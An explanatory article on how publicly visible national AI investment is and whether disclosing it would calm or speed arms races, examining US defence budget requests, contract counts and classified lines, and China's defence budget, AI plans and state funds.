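# Public disclosure of national AI investment and its effect on arms races

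## What national AI investment is and who can see it

National AI investment is all the money that a country's armed forces, civilian agencies, state-backed funds and private firms spend on artificial intelligence. Governments publish some of it, keep some of it secret, and have never managed to add up much of the rest. Other governments still have to estimate it, because few states set a military budget without some idea of what their rivals are doing. The study of AI budgets therefore shares an old question with the study of arms races, which is whether rivals would compete less or more if they could see each other's programmes clearly.

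A planner in a defence ministry has to propose next year's AI budget by a fixed date. She knows roughly what her own ministry spends but not what a rival spends, and the rival's planner does not know her figure either. This is an information asymmetry, in which one side knows something relevant that the other does not.

The planner can learn something about a rival's AI investment from procurement notices, company accounts and satellite images of data centres. Analysts use these to build open-source estimates (estimates from public material, unrelated to open-source software). She also has signals, which are actions or statements from which a rival infers something it cannot see directly. None of this is verification, which means checking a state's declaration by inspection, measurement or surveillance, and usually there is no declaration to check. Her country may fall behind if she guesses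 too low. Too high a guess wastes her ministry's money and leads the rival's planner, who sees her budget rise, to revise his own.

### Security dilemmas and arms races

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and arm in turn. The best-known statement of the idea is in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy that size threatened any state with a coast or trade it could attack, even if Britain meant no harm. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) credits Jervis with explaining how states with basically compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

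In a footnote, Jervis discusses a 1903 memorandum that W. G. Nicholson wrote for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain if only Britain built and would be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and its position would be unchanged. He concluded that building was the better choice. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither side built, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis. The omitted case is also the only one in which reliable knowledge of Russian plans could have saved Britain the money.

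Jervis uses two standard games to sort such situations. In the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is both sides' first choice, and each arms only because it fears the other will, so good information may be enough to stop the arming. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so information doesn't change its choice. If the players expect to keep playing indefinitely, restraint becomes possible. Whether disclosing AI budgets could help depends partly on which game the rivalry resembles, and the rivals may disagree about that.

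Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This excludes build-ups like the US Navy's in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently proceeded without regard to any other power. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied a stricter test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires two comparable rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 per cent a year where 4 to 5 per cent is normal. Scharre found no AI arms race, since one estimate put AI at about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal 2020. He thought "security dilemma" was the better description.

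That verdict is now old. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, report that the total US defence budget grew by more than 13 per cent to $1 trillion for fiscal 2026, though AI remains a modest part of it. Outsiders can't rerun Wallace's test on AI alone because they don't know how fast AI spending is growing in two rival countries.

Huntington also distinguished quantitative races, in which both sides multiply weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which each side tries to introduce a new kind of weapon. The question is "How much?" in the first and "How soon?" in the second. Budgets measure a quantitative race fairly well but a qualitative race poorly. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships of the line. New weapons replace old ones, and in Huntington's account costs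 rise significantly only when a state tries to keep both.

AI competition is both quantitative and qualitative. Chips and data centres accumulate much as battleships did and cost enormous sums, while a better training method may cost little and appear in no budget. People also disagree about whether the race has an end. Huntington compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, in which no lead lasts. But the word "race" suggests a finish line to most readers, as a critique of the metaphor in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the starkest version, a contest, presumably between the United States and China, in which each side places enormous value on reaching superintelligence first. A planner who believes in a finish line must avoid underestimating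 the rival even once, while one who expects another dash next year can recover from the mistake.

### The layers of the money

Military research is the layer of investment that the planner would most like to see. The defence ministry knows the figure, or at least its parts, and so do the legislators who vote the money, where a legislature has real control. What everyone else can see varies widely. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that only 99 of the 175 states with armed forces published any breakdown of their military budgets for 2021. Three broad categories, comparable to personnel or procurement, were enough to count as a breakdown, so a state could qualify without mentioning AI.

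The contracting office and the supplier know the price of a military AI purchase, and countries with open procurement often publish some version of it. Intelligence work is a large exception. Toh and Ayoub note that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify part or all of their AI spending.

Civilian public research is normally the easiest AI investment to see, because science agencies have little reason to hide their grants and some reason to advertise them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, could cite a single figure for non-defence AI research, the $1.8 billion in the president's budget request for fiscal 2023. That figure is out of date, but no comparably simple one existed for military AI.

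State-backed funds are less transparent. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) lists several bodies through which governments encourage technology with military uses, including India's iDEX programme and the NATO Innovation Fund. The managers of such a fund know where its money went, but outsiders tend to learn the size announced at launch and much less about how many of its investments were in AI or how much of the money has been spent.

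National AI investment also includes private capital spending, which at least in the United States is far larger than anything the armed forces spend on AI. Bego puts the largest American cloud companies' 2025 investment in data centres, computing and other infrastructure at over $300 billion. The companies know these figures, and those with public shareholders must report their capital spending, though they seldom separate AI clearly from everything else. Most of this spending is not military, but some of it pays for the computers on which military AI will run.

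Adding the layers together can count the same money more than once, because it can pass through several of them. For example, a state fund might buy a stake in a cloud company, which uses the money to build a data centre and then rents time in it to the army. A figure for "national AI spending" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers it includes.

### Why AI is harder to count than ships

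Shipyards are hard to hide, and finished warships are easy to count. But Scharre argues that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a missile or a tank.

Most military AI is software built into other systems, which makes it difficult to track. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, reported this problem when it tried to list the department's AI activities for Congress in 2021, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It could not give a total for AI spending because the budget had no line for AI. GAO also surveyed 39 Pentagon organisations and found no consistent definition of AI and no common method of tracking it. According to Defense One (2025), even the US Navy's biggest autonomy project, the MQ-25 refuelling drone, had no specific line in that year's budget request, partly because its components belonged to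 several other programmes.

Existing budget categories are a poor measure of AI spending. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026. Toh and Ayoub explain that this sum covers much more than the cost of putting AI into drones, but leaves out the AI that forecasts repairs, finds bottlenecks in supply chains or does office work.

AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. Bego calls the term "somewhat ill-defined" and treats dual use as a spectrum. Commercial cloud services and language models are towards the civilian end, but armed forces build them into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Software that guides drones to targets is near the military end, but it might also be used to monitor remote oil and gas installations. A rival cannot tell from the amount invested alone which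 use the money will serve.

Much of this AI also comes as a commercial service. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff access to commercial chatbots. Such a purchase involves no factory or test range, and the bill may well fall under running costs, which the 2021 list left out along with everything classified. AI spending was already hard to measure in 2018. When a reporter asked Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan that year what the Pentagon was spending on AI, he replied that one had to start with spending on the cloud, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon doesn't know how much it is spending on AI* (2018). Eight years later, officials at five US agencies, including Defense, still told GAO that "artificial intelligence pricing and overall cost" was a challenge in buying AI.

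The term "information asymmetry" does not quite fit here, because it assumes that somebody knows the total, and a government cannot disclose a total it does not have. The Pentagon has made some progress. GAO reports that the department issued a common AI vocabulary in 2023 and later produced a roadmap for tracking its AI investments. But a rival who finds no total cannot easily tell whether the government is hiding the figure or has never calculated it, and a nervous rival may well assume it is being hidden.

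### Requests, obligations and ceilings

Even a published figure can mean several things. Suppose a defence ministry wants software that sorts drone footage. It submits a budget request for 100 million, which the legislature may refuse. The legislature grants 80 million. The ministry then signs a five-year contract with a ceiling of 500 million, the most it could ever pay under that contract. In the first year it places orders for 30 million. This is its obligation, the money it has legally committed. By December it has paid 12 million.

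All of these numbers are correct, but newspapers will probably report the 500 million. A foreign analyst who records that as this year's spending will overstate the obligation by a factor of more than sixteen and the cash spent by a factor of more than forty. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. SIPRI distinguishes the initial budget, the revised budget and actual spending, and some governments report all three while others do not. Comparing one country's request with another's actual spending is misleading because governments may not spend what they request.

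### Spending, capability and intention

Even if the planner learned exactly what the rival had spent, she would still not know what the rival could do. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets combining augmented reality with AI. Toh and Ayoub write that the partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril. The $22 billion figure would have been a misleading measure of American capability, both because it was a limit rather than the amount spent and because the money that was spent did not produce a working headset.

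Estimates based on a country's resources can also be too low. According to Huntington, France was inferior to Britain in coal and iron in the 1850s, but by 1858 it had as many steam ships of the line as the Royal Navy, 29 each, because it had started early and concentrated its effort. AI capability is hard to measure even once it exists. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* asks how anyone would measure who is ahead, and adds that possessing advanced AI does not guarantee a strategic advantage.

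A state's intentions are even harder to judge. A fleet that guards merchant convoys can also blockade a port, so knowing its exact size does not reveal which use is planned. Statements of intent are of limited help. Huntington thought that a state which describes its needs in absolute terms, as a fixed amount of force regardless of what others have, is usually hiding a wish for superiority over a particular rival. Even a sincere statement is reliable only for a short time because, as Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors. A planner who completely trusts a rival's current government may therefore still arm against the next one.

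### Two expectations about openness

People have opposed expectations about disclosure. One is that it restrains an arms race, because planners who cannot see a rival's programme assume the worst and over-arm. The other is that it speeds the race up, because planners who learn that a rival is close behind or just ahead have a reason to hurry. Huntington gives support to both. He held that armed services inevitably overstate an opponent's strength, but also that states can race only if they have some information about each other's arms. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the question formally, comparing private information, where each side knows only its own capability, with public information, where both sides know both. It finds that disclosure can lower the danger when it shows that the rivals are far apart in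 capability and raise it when it shows that they are close.

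## What the United States publishes about its AI spending

The United States publishes thousands of pages that a foreign planner could use to study its AI spending, but they don't provide a single figure for AI. The Pentagon publishes its budget request and the books that justify it. Congress publishes the bills that grant or refuse the money, a public database records most contracts, and auditors later report on the accounts. Each stage adds detail. The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, contains six figures for different combinations of AI and autonomy: $29.5 billion, $46.0 billion, $54.0 billion, $54.6 billion, $58.5 billion and $102.5 billion.

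### The request and its justification

The process starts with the president's request. For fiscal 2027, the White House sent Congress a "skinny budget" of broad totals on 3 April 2026, and the Pentagon added figures for individual programmes on 21 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion. Of this, $1.1 trillion was discretionary money, which Congress grants each year in appropriations acts. The other $350 billion was mandatory money, which comes from other laws. The Pentagon assumed Congress would provide it in a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

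The main table in the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists $861.9 billion as the actual amount for fiscal 2025, $1,009.1 billion as the amount Congress enacted for 2026, and $1,450.0 billion as the amount requested for 2027. The 44 per cent increase from 2026 to 2027 would occur only if Congress approved the full request.

The justification books explain what each part of the request would buy, and outsiders usually learn the most from them. One example is the "AI Arsenal", a plan for government-owned computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes the Pentagon's plan to build hardened data centres at several sites, secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, and to install a first fleet of AI supercomputers in them. The Pentagon also said it wanted to stop paying for scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips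 that run most AI. A rival can learn from this what kind of hardware the United States wants and who would own it. But the passages are brief, and a rival could not work out from the price and description how many chips the money would buy.

The titles of budget lines can obscure AI spending even when nothing is secret. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which an attachment divides among three budget lines. Only one of them, worth $4.2 billion, has AI in its title, so a search of the line titles for AI would find about 9 per cent of the total. Another $12.3 billion comes under the general running costs of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages military networks. The remaining $29.5 billion is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense). That line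 also holds $1 billion for a new investment fund, which could invest in AI hardware too.

The type of account that holds the money can also mislead. The largest item in the request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to succeed the Replicator programme and find drones and the software that coordinates them. Its $53.6 billion of mandatory money is in a research account, under a category for components and prototypes, but about $16.9 billion of it would go on acquiring unmanned systems and encouraging their manufacture. A foreign analyst who took the account's title literally would therefore overestimate American research and underestimate American purchases. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that when journalists asked about this at the budget briefing, Lieutenant General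 Steven Whitney replied that research money suits a group whose designs change within weeks, and that the rules allow some purchases with it.

### One request, several totals

The $102.5 billion is the total under a heading called "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". It consists of $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance", $46.0 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $500 million for projects such as AI-assisted intelligence reporting and maintenance. The last three, which are labeled as AI, add up to $48.9 billion, slightly less than half of the total.

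How much of the drone money counts as AI is a matter of judgement. Besides the $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, the Department of War lists $14.4 billion for defence against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.3 billion for training people and organising units. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and interfaces that let drones work together, the part that most resembles AI development. An analyst could reasonably count anywhere from about $50 billion upwards of the whole $102.5 billion as AI, depending on how much of the drone spending she includes.

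The table shows what the main figures cover and how much of each depended on the reconciliation bill. All are requests, and all but the first are for fiscal 2027.

| Request | What it covers | Amount that needed the 2027 reconciliation bill |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 billion (fiscal 2026) | Autonomy and autonomous systems | Not applicable |
| $29.5 billion | AI Arsenal data centres and supercomputers | All |
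| $46.0 billion | Sovereign AI infrastructure, including the $29.5 billion | All |
| $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems across the armed forces | At least $39.2 billion |
| $54.6 billion | DAWG, including defence against drones | $53.6 billion |
| $58.5 billion | AI and the network that links sensors, commanders and weapons | At least $46.0 billion |
| $102.5 billion | DAWG's mandatory money, AI infrastructure and two smaller AI items | All |

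DAWG, the AI Arsenal and the $102.5 billion heading together account for $103.5 billion, because the heading already contains the whole AI Arsenal and all but $1.0 billion of DAWG's money. Adding the three figures gives $186.6 billion, which counts some of the money more than once.

The names are also inconsistent. The Department of War uses "AI Arsenal" for the whole $46.0 billion, while the Congressional Research Service uses it for the $29.5 billion line. A reader who saw the larger figure first might mistake the difference for a budget cut of about a third. The department also describes the $58.5 billion in one chapter as money for AI and its command network, and in another simply as "investment in AI".

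Comparisons with the previous year also need care. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the request for $54.6 billion was an increase of more than 24,000 per cent. But the Pentagon described the drone money as a multi-year investment, and its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that the armed services would carry out many of the programmes. The money would therefore have been spent over more than a year, some of it on other organisations' purchases.

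Of DAWG's $54.6 billion, the $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems is the closer match to the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomy in fiscal 2026, because it excludes defence against drones, for which the Pentagon made a separate request of $3.1 billion that year. On that comparison the autonomy request quadrupled, but almost all of the increase depended on the reconciliation bill. Without the $39.2 billion that relied on the bill, the request was $14.8 billion, only about 10 per cent more than in 2026. The categories may not match exactly, and the 2026 request also assumed some reconciliation money.

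### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

Congress deals with a defence budget request in two steps. An authorisation act sets policy and the amount a programme may receive, and an appropriations act provides the money. Outsiders can see where Congress disagreed with the Pentagon in the committee reports and funding tables that accompany both kinds of bill.

The tables were of limited use for AI in 2026. In June, both armed services committees and the House appropriators approved the $1.0 billion that the Pentagon wanted for DAWG in the regular budget. They included nothing for the AI Arsenal, because the Pentagon had requested money for it only in the reconciliation bill. In November, the Senate appropriators' draft moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into the regular budget, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, and spread the drone money across the armed services,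 according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even if the $3 billion came on top of the $1.0 billion, DAWG would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon had asked for. Spreading the money across the services may also make it harder for outsiders to follow.

Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that House Republicans proposed a version of the reconciliation bill in July with $60 billion for defence, and that the House adopted the budget resolution behind it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. Trump then urged Republican senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January. But Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", as quoted in Newsroom America's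 *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Carter (2026) reported on 9 December, in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, that the annual authorisation bill left out the $350 billion. An authorisation bill does not provide money in any case. The $1.15 trillion in her title exceeds the Pentagon's regular request because the bill also covers defence work elsewhere, such as the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programme.

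The Pentagon was running on a stopgap law, which was due to expire on 11 December according to Smith (2026) in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. The only full-year funding described in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) is for Congress, military construction and veterans. Stopgap laws normally hold programmes to about the previous year's level, which for DAWG was $225.9 million.

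By 9 December, more than two months into the fiscal year, Congress had enacted none of the $102.5 billion. A rival that recorded the sum in April as American spending on AI and autonomy would have counted money that Congress had not provided.

If the reconciliation bill had passed, outsiders might also have learned less from it than from an ordinary appropriation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided about $152 billion for defence, funded broad purposes as well as specific weapons. The law came without the usual explanatory statement linking each provision to a budget line, and the Pentagon decided afterwards how to distribute much of the money. Hurst said that mandatory money gave the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds".

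### Counting contracts

Contract records have an advantage over budgets because they cover agreements the government has signed. They list the amount obligated separately from the contract ceiling, and they often name the supplier. However, it is difficult to decide which contracts are for AI.

The best-known count is from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a commercial collection of federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, and their potential value was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 1,319 of the contracts and $90.7 billion, or almost 99 per cent, of the potential value.

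The potential value is nearly thirteen times the obligations. Denford and colleagues found that most of the potential value comes from contracts in which the government negotiates the price of each order separately and does not have to spend up to the ceiling. Where several suppliers compete for orders under one shared ceiling, counting that ceiling once for each supplier inflates the total further.

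The $7.2 billion figure is more reliable, but it covers about 30 months, so the average is roughly $2.9 billion a year. The previous Brookings count was $675 million obligated in the 20 months to September 2023. The new figure is more than ten times as large, but the increase is about sevenfold after adjusting for the length of the two periods. Some of this rapid growth may come from a change in wording. If officials now write "AI" in descriptions where they once wrote "data analytics", the count rises even if they are buying the same things.

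The search method misses contracts in several ways. A description may refer to machine learning, computer vision or a product's name and never mention AI. A contract for a drone or a radar may include a great deal of AI that its one-line description doesn't mention. Federal rules also keep classified contracts out of the public database, so no search terms would find them. Because the count covers only contracts, it also leaves out grants and the salaries of government researchers.

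The method also overcounts. A large contract for logistics or office support may mention AI as one tool among many, and the search then counts the whole contract. "AI" can also stand for something else. Denford and colleagues describe no step for removing either kind of contract. There is no good reason to expect the omissions and overcounts to cancel out, particularly for the potential value, where one wrongly included contract with a huge ceiling could outweigh hundreds of small ones that the search missed.

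Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The article gives the Defense Department 657 contracts in 2024, although the whole 2024 set contains only 489. It also attributes 98 per cent of AI spending to two industry codes, but the new obligations it reports for them are $366 million and $17 million, far less than 98 per cent of $7.2 billion. Figures from the earlier edition may have remained in the text. The broad finding that military contracts dominate probably still holds because the margin is so large, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

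Civilian agencies appear to spend little on AI in this count. The Department of Health and Human Services had AI contracts potentially worth $138 million and NASA had $45 million, and the researchers call everything outside defence a "rounding error". But science agencies fund much of their research through grants to universities, which a search of contracts misses. The better source for civilian research is NITRD, an interagency programme for computing research that collects AI figures from the agencies and publishes them in a supplement to the president's budget. Each agency decides what counts as AI, so the totals are comparable from year to year only if the agencies keep the same definitions.

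### Audits and inventories

The last stage is the audit. The Pentagon failed its ninth in 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary of news from the trade publication Breaking Defense, and Hurst told reporters that the department had changed its audit strategy. It now expects to pass in 2028. A failed audit means that the auditors could not find enough reliable evidence to confirm the accounts, not that money has disappeared.

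The audit failure has limited consequences for AI, since even a clean audit would not produce a total for AI spending. Auditors check whether the department can account for its money and property, and they have no reason to separate AI from other software. But if the Pentagon cannot fully support its accounts for aircraft parts and buildings, outsiders have little reason to assume that its figures for a loosely defined technology are accurate.

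An inventory of AI projects comes closer to what a foreign planner would want. The Pentagon's first one, which GAO reviewed in 2022, left out classified activities and projects paid for from running costs. The 2027 request shows some progress, since it contains explicit AI items with prices, which nobody could find in the budget in 2021. However, its $12.3 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure falls under running costs, which the first inventory's rules excluded.

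Congress's own analysts also have trouble with the published documents. For some programmes, the Congressional Research Service had to ask the Pentagon for additional data, which a foreign analyst cannot do. The service keeps that data on file and warns that its tables may omit classified funding and some requests for mandatory funding.

### Where classified programmes drop out

The Pentagon's published budget total includes classified programmes, often in lines with titles such as "Classified Programs". But the public cannot tell how much of that money is for AI.

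The Pentagon discloses more about some AI projects than others. For some, such as Drone Dominance, it gives a price and a purpose and withholds the rest. For others, it publishes a price with almost no purpose. The whole public explanation of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is that it "will accelerate disruptive capabilities", followed by a note that details are available at a higher classification. The attachment adds only that the money belongs to a research line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations". Sometimes the Pentagon includes an AI project in a larger classified line, where no outsider can identify it. Congressional committees then put their decisions on secret programmes into classified annexes to the defence bills, so the public funding tables do not show what Congress changed.

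Several laws set the limits of this secrecy. The government must publish the total it requests for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and much of the rest of the intelligence system. Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, it must also publish the total that Congress appropriated. The law requires no breakdown, so the government doesn't have to disclose how much intelligence spending goes to AI. The Pentagon must report to the defence committees by 1 March each year on special access programmes, military projects with tighter controls than ordinary secrets. In some cases the defence secretary can withhold information even from those committees, as long as the chair and the senior minority member of each receive it. A handful of legislators may therefore be the only people outside the executive branch who know about a particular AI programme.

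### Arguments about the secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for details. If a budget line named the enemy system an AI tool was meant to defeat, the enemy would know what to repair. Several years of figures for the same line would also help it estimate when the tool would be ready. The danger may be greater with software than with ships, because the other side can respond faster. Whitney told DefenseScoop that drones and the defences against them now change in weeks, while defence production normally takes years. The Department of War also argues that competitors are trying to acquire American military technology by legal and illegal means, and a detailed budget would help them decide where to look.

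These are weak arguments for hiding totals. Knowing how much was spent doesn't help an opponent copy or jam a system, and the Pentagon published the $2.4 billion figure while hiding what the money was for. Another argument is that totals reveal priorities. A sudden rise in one small budget line can give away a breakthrough, but this argument is much weaker for a figure covering all military AI, in which a single project would be hard to notice.

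Members of Congress have complained more about how little the Pentagon tells them, and how irregularly it asks for money, than about secrecy towards foreigners. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, told Air Force officials in April that he would put their priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental", a separate request for the costs of the war with Iran. Pentagon officials had admitted that the supplemental request might overlap with the 2027 budget, so an outsider could count some weapons twice. Senate appropriators said they moved their $69 billion because important programmes needed stable and predictable funding.

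Officials had said little in public about what DAWG did, even as they asked for more than 240 times the group's previous budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the $1.0 billion in regular funding, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would limit DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier defence acts had required.

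## What China and other states publish

A foreign planner has to choose among several totals for American AI spending. For China, there is one total for the entire armed forces and none for AI. China's AI plans, state funds and military purchasing notices provide more detail, but officials publish this information for legislators, investors or suppliers, and a planner can't add it up to get a total for AI spending.

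### The defence budget

China's Ministry of Finance reports each March to the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. Its *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) lists 1.909561 trillion yuan, or about $277 billion, for national defence in 2026, 7 per cent more than in 2025 and 42 per cent of what the central government plans to spend directly. The report describes what the armed forces will do with the money in two sentences, the second of which is about veterans, and does not divide the total by service, by weapon or even between pay and equipment.

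The ministry also reports what the government spent the year before. It put defence spending in 2025 at 1.784665 trillion yuan, or 100 per cent of the budgeted amount. None of the other six main items matched its budget so closely. An outsider can't tell whether the armed forces are unusually good at keeping to a budget or the ministry repeats the planned figure.

The legislature's deputies are the report's first readers, but the Chinese government also uses the total abroad. That single figure is enough for it to argue that its defence spending "remains comparatively modest" as a share of the economy, per citizen and per soldier (Defense News, *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%*, 2026).

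Sources disagree about what China's official defence budget covers. Free Press Journal's *China Announces 7% Hike In Defence Budget Amidst World Chaos* lists defence-related research, some capital spending and internal security among the items it excludes, but China's 2019 defence white paper counts research and development as part of equipment spending. Both could be true if the defence budget pays for some military research and civilian ministries pay for the rest. AI research could easily be funded either way. Outside estimates of China's total military spending are higher than the official figure, with the Pentagon's 32 to 63 per cent above it.

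Some AI money must be elsewhere in the state's accounts, but it is no easier to find there. The central government plans to spend 426.42 billion yuan on science and technology in 2026, up 10 per cent. The finance ministry names "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, as an industry it wants to foster, but gives no amount. The central budget also covers only part of public science spending. Governments at all levels spent 5.4 trillion yuan on science and technology from 2021 to 2025, almost 1.1 trillion a year, while the central government itself spent 388 billion in 2025. Most of the rest presumably went through local budgets, which local legislatures approve separately.

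China also has three national budgets besides the general one, according to *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* by ChinaPower, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One of them, the government funds budget, receives the money from special long-term bonds. In 2026 the government plans to use 800 billion yuan from these bonds, equal to about two-fifths of the defence budget, for "major national strategies and security capacity-building in key areas". Some of it may pay for AI and much of it may have nothing to do with the military, but the description is too vague to tell.

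### AI plans and white papers

China's national AI plans are much more specific than its budgets, but not about public spending. In the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in size by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Foreign readers have sometimes mistaken these targets for spending. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council set targets for adoption instead, with the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

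The plans are mainly instructions to ministries and provinces, and signals to companies about where the government will offer support. A foreign planner can learn from them which technologies China's leaders want and by when, but not what the state will pay or how much of the effort is military. The armed forces have their own five-year plan, which the government mentions in public but does not release.

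China's defence white papers are the documents it most obviously writes for foreigners. The government has published 11 since 1995, with varying detail about spending, according to ChinaPower's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015, since updated). Those from 1998 to 2008 compared China's budget with those of countries such as Japan and Russia. The most recent, from 2019, divided spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment for each year from 2010 to 2017. Equipment accounted for 41 per cent in 2017. The 2019 paper also named AI as one of the technologies changing warfare but gave no figure for it. A planner who relies on the white papers is therefore using a nine-year-old breakdown with no AI category.

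China's defence ministry also publishes far less information on its English website than on its Chinese one, according to Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025). The ministry's stated aim when it designed the English site in 2009 was to suit the conventions of communicating with foreigners and the interests of overseas readers.

### State investment funds

China's central and local governments also invest through funds that buy shares in companies. Announcements of these funds contain some of the largest AI figures that China publishes, but officials usually give a fund's target size, which can be far from what the state has spent.

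The founders of China's National AI Industry Investment Fund registered it in January 2025 with capital of 60.06 billion yuan, about $8 billion, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. Registered capital is the amount owners have undertaken to contribute, and they may pay it in over several years. The Star's headline three months later, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), could therefore lead a reader to think wrongly that $8 billion was on its way to AI companies. Zhang (2025) reports that the fund's main investor put in the full 60 billion yuan, but the managers still have to buy shares in companies, which then have to spend the proceeds on chips, salaries or something else. The registration record shows only the registered capital, not how much has been paid in, invested or spent.

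The AI fund's 60 billion yuan is not all new money. It came from the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund for the chip industry known as the Big Fund, which has registered capital of 344 billion yuan. Adding the two funds to get 404 billion therefore counts the AI fund's money twice. Fortune (2024) described the 344 billion as "raised", which suggests cash in hand, while The Star called it registered capital, which suggests only a commitment.

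The announced size of other funds includes private investors' money. In January 2026, state funds in Shanghai planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into a group of smaller funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The state funds' planned share was therefore about a fifth of the total. The city had invited fund managers to apply, and 53 organisations did. This suggests that such announcements are meant for managers and co-investors, who find a fund more attractive when its total is large.

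Funds that invest in other funds make total state investment harder to calculate. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) describes three new regional funds, each worth more than 50 billion yuan, that form one level of a three-level national fund. Anyone who adds the levels together will count some of the money two or three times.

Money can also go back to the state. The finance ministry reports that central spending from the state capital budget, which handles the profits of state-owned companies, fell by 16.6 per cent in 2025. The main reason was that the government had withdrawn some of its capital from investment funds. The ministry also promised closer monitoring in 2026 to "prevent funds from lying idle or being diverted to other uses", which suggests that investment funds do not always invest what they announce.

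SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy, estimates that government venture capital funds actually invested $912 billion over a decade. About 23 per cent of this, or $210 billion, went to AI-related firms. But the researchers counted 1.4 million such firms, which works out at about $150,000 each. A definition that broad must include many companies that use some AI but would not worry a rival state.

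### Military purchasing notices

The most revealing Chinese documents about military AI, and the least prominent, are the procurement notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which publishes some of its requests for bids and the names of some winners. Its procurement website opened in 2015, partly to help private companies enter the defence market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. The transparency was mainly for Chinese suppliers, who need to know what the army wants before they can bid.

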